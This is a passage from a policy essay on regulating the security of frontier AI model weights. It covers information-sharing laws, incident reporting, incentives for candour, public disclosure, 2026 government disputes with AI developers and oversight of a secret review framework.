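In May a different inspector asks for the January version, and the fingerprint matches. She reads what her predecessor read, then goes into the server hall to look at the new cards. If someone had since changed 34 minutes to 4, she would know that the text was different but not which line had changed.

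A thief who broke into the regulator in March would learn that the licensee used a vulnerable make of card somewhere and had a serious repair due by the end of April. That would help him, but much less than the full plan. In the break-even test, the design mainly lowers E, the extra chance of theft after a leak. The hardware list is the riskiest item on file, but a patient spy could probably compile much of it from purchase records and job adverts, and it lets the regulator match a warning to a licensee the night it arrives.

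The regulator would then need the network design within hours, before an inspector could reach Site C. The licence could require the licensee to open its own locker to two named officials for 48 hours. The regulator should rehearse this every year, because a licensee that has never done it may discover during an attack that the officials' logins have expired.

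## Enforcement, trust and public accountability under secrecy

A licensee that trusts the regulator to keep a secret may still not want to share it. Suppose the licensee discovers that the alert on Site C's maintenance ports has been going to a former engineer. It can fix this in ten minutes and tell nobody. If it reports the mistake, the regulator may fine it, a shareholder's lawyer may later ask for the report, and the Pentagon may hear of it while deciding whether to renew a contract. Safeguards against spies, such as locked safes, don't address these risks.

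An intelligence agency has other reasons to withhold information. The licensee's staff could leak a warning, or the company could use it for its own ends, such as hinting to customers that a competitor is under attack or demanding the full briefing in a lawsuit against the government. The agency can stop briefing a company that does this, but it can't undo the loss of a source. Congress has done more to address the companies' fears than the agencies'.

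### The 2015 Act and its expiry dates

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", which describe an attack or a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and "defensive measures", which detect or stop one. Nobody can sue a company for sharing this information through the approved channels, and agencies must withhold it from FOIA requesters. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) adds that companies keep any legal privilege and trade-secret protection in what they share and do not break antitrust law by sharing it with each other.

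The Act also bars federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement actions. They may still draw on it when writing general cybersecurity rules and use it to investigate certain crimes, including espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

The Act would probably cover a licensee's report that someone had plugged a strange laptop into a port at Site C, even if the licensee sent the report straight to its own regulator. It would not cover a guard roster. The network design is a harder case, because parts of it might count as defensive measures. The licensee could then argue that the Act bars the regulator from refusing a licence because the design is poor, so a licensing law would have to say that the Act does not apply to security plans.

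The Act gives intelligence agencies much less. A company must obey lawful restrictions on a warning it receives, but the Act itself sets no penalty for ignoring them. Agencies must have procedures for sharing threat information, including classified reports for people with clearances, but no company is entitled to a particular warning.

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. A spending bill revived it on 12 November until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days, and on 3 February Trump signed a renewal to the end of September that was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Companies that had shared information during the gap were therefore protected, but their lawyers could not have promised them that in October. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity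 Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* notes that the February law changed only the date. Information that a company shares before a lapse stays protected, but the chemical plants could not be sure that theirs would when their programme ended.

The latest extension of the Act runs to 11 December 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes Senator Rand Paul, chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, as the main obstacle to a longer extension, because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech. Industry groups told House leaders in July that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act.

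The House has passed an extension to 2035 as part of the annual defence policy bill. The extension would also require the government to maintain the ability to share indicators in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July to start debating its own version, too few votes to proceed. By mid-November the bill's future was uncertain because the parties disagreed about defence spending and Iran, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). A licensee deciding today whether to tell the government about a flaw that will take until April to fix cannot know whether its later reports will have the same protection.

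### Mandatory reports under CIRCIA

Sharing under the 2015 Act is voluntary. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. The final rule went to the White House for review by 1 October 2026 and will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. The rule will cover most larger companies in 16 sectors, including information technology. A large AI developer would probably have to file a report if an intruder copied its weights over the network.

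CIRCIA protects these reports much as the 2015 Act protects shared indicators. The public can't obtain them under FOIA, and nobody can sue a company for filing one. Courts can't admit the report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence. They can still admit the access logs behind the report, so investors could use the facts of a theft in court but not the company's account of it to CISA.

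Regulators may not act against a company based solely on information from its report to CISA, unless they let companies meet their own reporting rules by filing with CISA. They may still investigate and find the same facts themselves.

A company that does not file loses much of this protection. CISA can ask it for the facts and then issue a subpoena. If the answers suggest grounds for a penalty or prosecution, CISA may pass them to a regulator or the Attorney General, who may use them. A licensee is safer reporting a theft on the second day than waiting to see whether anyone notices.

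### What a licensing regulator can promise

CISA can make these promises because it doesn't decide whether a company may operate. A licensing regulator does, and it has to base that decision on what the company tells it. If the regulator could never use a filing against the company that submitted it, a developer could make itself immune from penalties for every weakness in its plan by listing them all on the first day. The regulator needs to be able to order repairs, suspend a licence and punish lies, whatever the source of its information.

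The regulator could still promise not to fine a company for some of the violations it reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done this for pilots for decades. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can report it to NASA within ten days, and NASA removes the names before anyone studies the report. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it normally imposes no penalty. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with a recent violation.

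An AI version might read:

> If a licensee reports a weakness within ten days of finding it and repairs it by the agreed date, the regulator may not fine the licensee for the weakness. The regulator may still order repairs or suspend the licence. This section does not protect a licensee that lied, hid a theft of weights, or reported only after it learned of an inspection.

The licensee could report the misdirected alert in February without risking a fine. If it also promised to replace the old cards by the end of April and then forgot, the regulator could fine it for missing the date. Under the clause, however, a company can avoid having to report weaknesses by not looking for them, so the licence would have to require regular tests by outsiders, such as the ones who broke into the licensee's network.

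A simple calculation shows how generous the promise has to be. Let F be the fine if an inspector finds an unreported weakness, p the chance that one does, R the fine if the licensee reports it first, and C everything else that reporting costs the licensee, such as a lost contract or a lawsuit. A licensee that cares only about money will report the weakness if:

R + C < p × F

As an invented example, suppose F is $10 million and p is 30%, so that silence costs the licensee $3 million on average. If C is $1 million, the regulator could still charge a fine of up to $2 million and get the report. But if the licensee expects reporting to lose it a contract worth $4 million in profit, reporting would cost more than silence even with no fine. The regulator would then have to inspect often enough to raise p above 40%, or persuade the licensee that whoever awards the contract wouldn't see its report.

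Some lawmakers want to separate fact-finding from punishment. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House bill, would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI. The board would have no enforcement power, and nobody could face civil or criminal liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Witnesses might speak more freely to such a board than to a regulator. But the board would investigate only after the theft, and it could not require anyone to secure the nine ports.

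### A customer, a regulator and a source of intelligence

The contract in that calculation matters because an AI developer deals with the same government in several capacities. The Pentagon buys its models, the Commerce Department can restrict their export, and the intelligence agencies may know who is trying to steal them. Within a few months in 2026, Anthropic came into conflict with both the Pentagon and the Commerce Department.

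The first dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government and ordered agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

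The government defended the designation as a lawful security measure. It argued that Anthropic could keep hidden access to its models after the Pentagon installed them. It also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a sign that officials could not rely on it. Anthropic said the government was punishing it for its views.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin largely agreed with Anthropic and permanently blocked the designation. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found Anthropic had no such access to models in national security systems. She also noted that days before calling the company a danger, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to make it supply its technology. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that she accepted that the Pentagon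 may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, and that she rejected Anthropic's claim that the government had violated the separation of powers. Her ruling did not decide Anthropic's second case, which is in a federal appeals court.

The second dispute was over security. Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide in June because the administration had barred foreign nationals from using them, and the company could not tell which of its users were foreign. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* gives two reported reasons for the order: unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models, and users could in limited cases bypass the safeguards on public ones. Anthropic considered the known bypass too narrow to justify the order, but officials could fairly reply that a model with unusual hacking ability leaves little room for error. The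 company had also just apologised for secretly limiting Fable 5's answers to users it suspected of copying its technology, which probably made it harder to ask for trust.

Both reported reasons are facts that a security regulator would want a developer to report immediately. It is unclear how officials learned of them, but a developer that saw two of its competitor's products shut down within days will be more reluctant to volunteer similar information. The two sides agreed on new safeguards within three weeks, so a regulator with a settled procedure might have achieved the same result without the shutdown.

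The disputes can also affect the intelligence a company receives. When an agency ends a company's contracts under NSPM-11, it can make an exception for threat-intelligence sharing, but only with extra oversight and where the relationship is "necessary to responsibly steward" national security. The administration can argue that the exception is generous because it keeps warnings flowing to a company it no longer wants to buy from. A developer may still worry, because the exception is temporary and depends on the same agency head who ended the contracts. The June executive order on model testing has prompted a similar worry because it gives officials a say in who gets early access to models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said this could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported.

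Andrew Ferguson's roles also overlap. He chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is investigating several leading AI companies, and is a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force. His investigation should compel executives to testify and hand over documents, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Force is considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies. A developer under investigation that described its weaknesses to the Force to get better threat warnings would also be disclosing them to its investigator.

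A licensing law could forbid the regulator from sharing security filings with officials who award contracts or investigate other matters, except when a filing is evidence of a serious crime. The Pentagon does need to know if a supplier cannot protect its models, but it could ask the supplier directly, as S. 5601 proposes, so that the company knows which part of the government it is answering.

### What regulators tell the public about security failures

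Rules like these make a company more candid by limiting who learns of its failures. They exclude the public, and two other industries show how much the public can lose.

Until 2004 anyone could look up a US nuclear plant's security inspection results on the same NRC web page as its safety record. Each finding had a colour, from green for very low significance to red for high. Fearing that the security findings could help terrorists choose a target, the NRC stopped publishing them in August 2004, so people near a plant could no longer tell whether its guards had passed.

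The NRC partly reversed this in 2006, when it began publishing the cover letters of its security inspection reports. Residents can learn from a letter whether inspectors found a problem and whether it was more than minor, but not whether the fault lay in, for example, a fence, a lock or a sleeping guard. Congress had already required the NRC to report every year on its mock attacks on plants, in a classified version and a public one.

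Grid regulators started from a different position and ended up more secretive. When NERC penalised a utility for breaking cybersecurity rules, it published a redacted account of the violations without the utility's name. In January 2019 it announced a $10 million penalty against an unnamed utility for 127 violations. Customers of large utilities could read about the violations but could not be sure whether their own utility had committed them.

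In August 2019 staff at FERC and NERC proposed to reverse which parts of a penalty filing were public. They would publish the utility's name, the standard it broke and the penalty, and keep the description of the violation secret. Supporters argued that customers had a right to know and that publicity would get executives' attention. Utilities replied that an attacker could work out where to look from the name and the standard alone. In September 2020 the staff dropped the idea. NERC would instead ask FERC to protect the entire filing as CEII, and would stop posting even the redacted versions.

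The utilities' argument is partly right. A utility's name, a date and the standard for remote access together give a fair hint about where the utility is vulnerable, especially if repairs take a year. But the original proposal could have addressed this by withholding the name until the utility had finished the repairs. Full secrecy also covers utilities that fixed everything long ago, which it protects only from embarrassment.

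An AI regulator would find the nuclear approach easier to copy. After the inspection at Site C, it could publish this:

> Inspectors visited the licensee in January and found one problem of more than minor significance. The licensee put a temporary fix in place the same day. Inspectors will check the permanent repair.

A foreign intelligence service would learn that one of three sites had a weakness that is now partly fixed. That is a real drawback, and a regulator facing state attackers might sensibly wait for the permanent repair before publishing. Leaving out the licensee's name would help less than it did for utilities, because there are hundreds of utilities and perhaps a dozen frontier developers.

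### The secret framework

In August 2026, the White House kept the rules of its voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before release secret. Companies use the framework. OpenAI submitted Astra for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive", CBS News reported. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or say that one took place.

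Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from unnamed people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. While the government reviews a model, the developer must keep it in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. If that account is accurate, the framework contains some of the few federal security expectations for frontier developers, but smaller developers cannot read them even though they might have to meet them one day.

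The June executive order classifies the cyber benchmark and the threshold for a covered model. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order does not classify the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

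Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text on 1 September. The group argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers get them first, without any legislation authorizing this. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Bot Mutiny, a small news site, based its report on the government's letter and index, which Protect Democracy had posted.

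The records fall into three groups, and the case for secrecy differs for each. Twenty-eight are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may have early access to a model. The government says it derived these names from companies' confidential customer lists. A foreign intelligence service would want such a list because the partners have access to unreleased models and may guard that access less well than the developer does, so withholding the names seems reasonable.

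The government's answer to the question of what legal authority it relied on is a seven-page draft executive order, which it is withholding as privileged advice. Privilege is a normal ground for refusal, but an explanation of presidential powers would be of little use to a spy, and the government could publish one without releasing the draft.

The remaining record is the framework, also seven pages long. The government withholds it as classified, as internal advice, and under the 2015 Act. Its use of the Act is surprising, because the Act protects indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government, and officials wrote the framework. Three developers commented on a draft, so the framework may contain some of their information, but that would justify deleting only a paragraph. The claim that disclosure could cause "grave damage" is also hard to reconcile with August's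 remark about unclassified information, though officials can classify a document later. No court seems to have ruled on any of this yet.

The campaign for publication crosses party lines. Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups signed a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories listed in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) range from Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute. The campaign's supporters have different aims. Adam Thierer of R Street objects to a "de facto licensing regime", while Representative Lori Trahan wants stronger oversight by a civilian agency (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Smaller developers told Nolan that customers might prefer models that appear to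 have government approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes a similar point about open-source developers, most of whom missed the preview.

### How much secrecy a licence needs

The best argument for secrecy is that defenders have to fix every weakness, while an attacker needs only one. If a regulator publicly criticizes a developer, a foreign intelligence service learns where to start, and the people harmed by a stolen model would gain little from having read the warning. Secrecy also makes companies more willing to admit problems. If the press covered each report to the regulator, C in the calculation above would rise for every licensee.

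The best argument for disclosure comes from the Pentagon dispute. Judge Lin reached her conclusion after the government had to produce documents, including emails between Anthropic's chief executive and a senior Pentagon official. At a July hearing she said the record had "gotten worse for the government" as a result, according to FedScoop. If the Pentagon had acted through a secret licence under secret rules, outsiders might never have known enough to ask whether it was retaliating. The same secrecy could hide a regulator's leniency toward a friendly company, which would have no reason to sue.

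The argument for publication is strongest for rules, penalties and the regulator's reasons, which are of little use to an attacker. It is weak for network diagrams, night staffing and repairs in progress. A licence could make the first group public by default and protect the second. Much of the 2026 debate has been about the first group, which suggests that the government has kept more secret than the threat requires.

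### Who can check the regulator

Even a regulator that publishes its rules and penalties will withhold the evidence behind them, so somebody outside it has to read that evidence.

Members of Congress can read classified material without a clearance, although their aides need one. A committee could ask why the regulator approved a plan with nine open ports, and cut the regulator's budget if the answer was unsatisfactory. But members are busy, few know much about server hardware, and they may be unable to explain their concerns to voters. A law could require the regulator to brief the committees twice a year on every licensee, and let each committee publish a short unclassified judgment on whether the regulator was doing its job. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote in a September letter that lawmakers currently have no "meaningful insight" into whether AI companies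 keep even their own security commitments.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, have the time and access that members of Congress lack. They produced the best public accounts of CISA's failing threat feed and of FERC's loose handling of its grid study. But their independence is weak, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night. The White House offices that run the voluntary framework have no inspector general, though the departments that work with them do. The lack of one in those offices is a good reason to put a security regulator in an ordinary agency.

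A yearly public report could give the number of inspections, serious findings and overdue repairs, and the total fines. These figures would show whether the regulator was active but not whether its findings were correct, since a year without serious findings may mean excellent defences or lax inspections. The report would be more informative if an inspector general repeated a few inspections and published how often the two sets of findings agreed.

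An expiry date on secrecy lets historians and voters judge old decisions, and an official who knows that her letter will become public in five years may write it more carefully. But an expiry date doesn't help people who need to know about a danger now. Somebody also has to enforce it, because an agency that can renew a restriction will often find that easier than reviewing whether the restriction is still needed.

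**Whistleblowers.** Employees are the people most likely to know that a company is lying to its regulator. Since the 1970s, federal law has protected nuclear workers from dismissal for raising safety concerns, and they can complain to the Labor Department if an employer retaliates. An AI licence should include the same protection and list who an employee may tell, such as the regulator, an inspector general and congressional committees.

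The law would also have to provide a safe way to make the report. If the night engineer at Site C has to describe the nine ports in an ordinary web form or email, her warning will be stored on the kind of system whose contents intruders have already read at the Comptroller's office.
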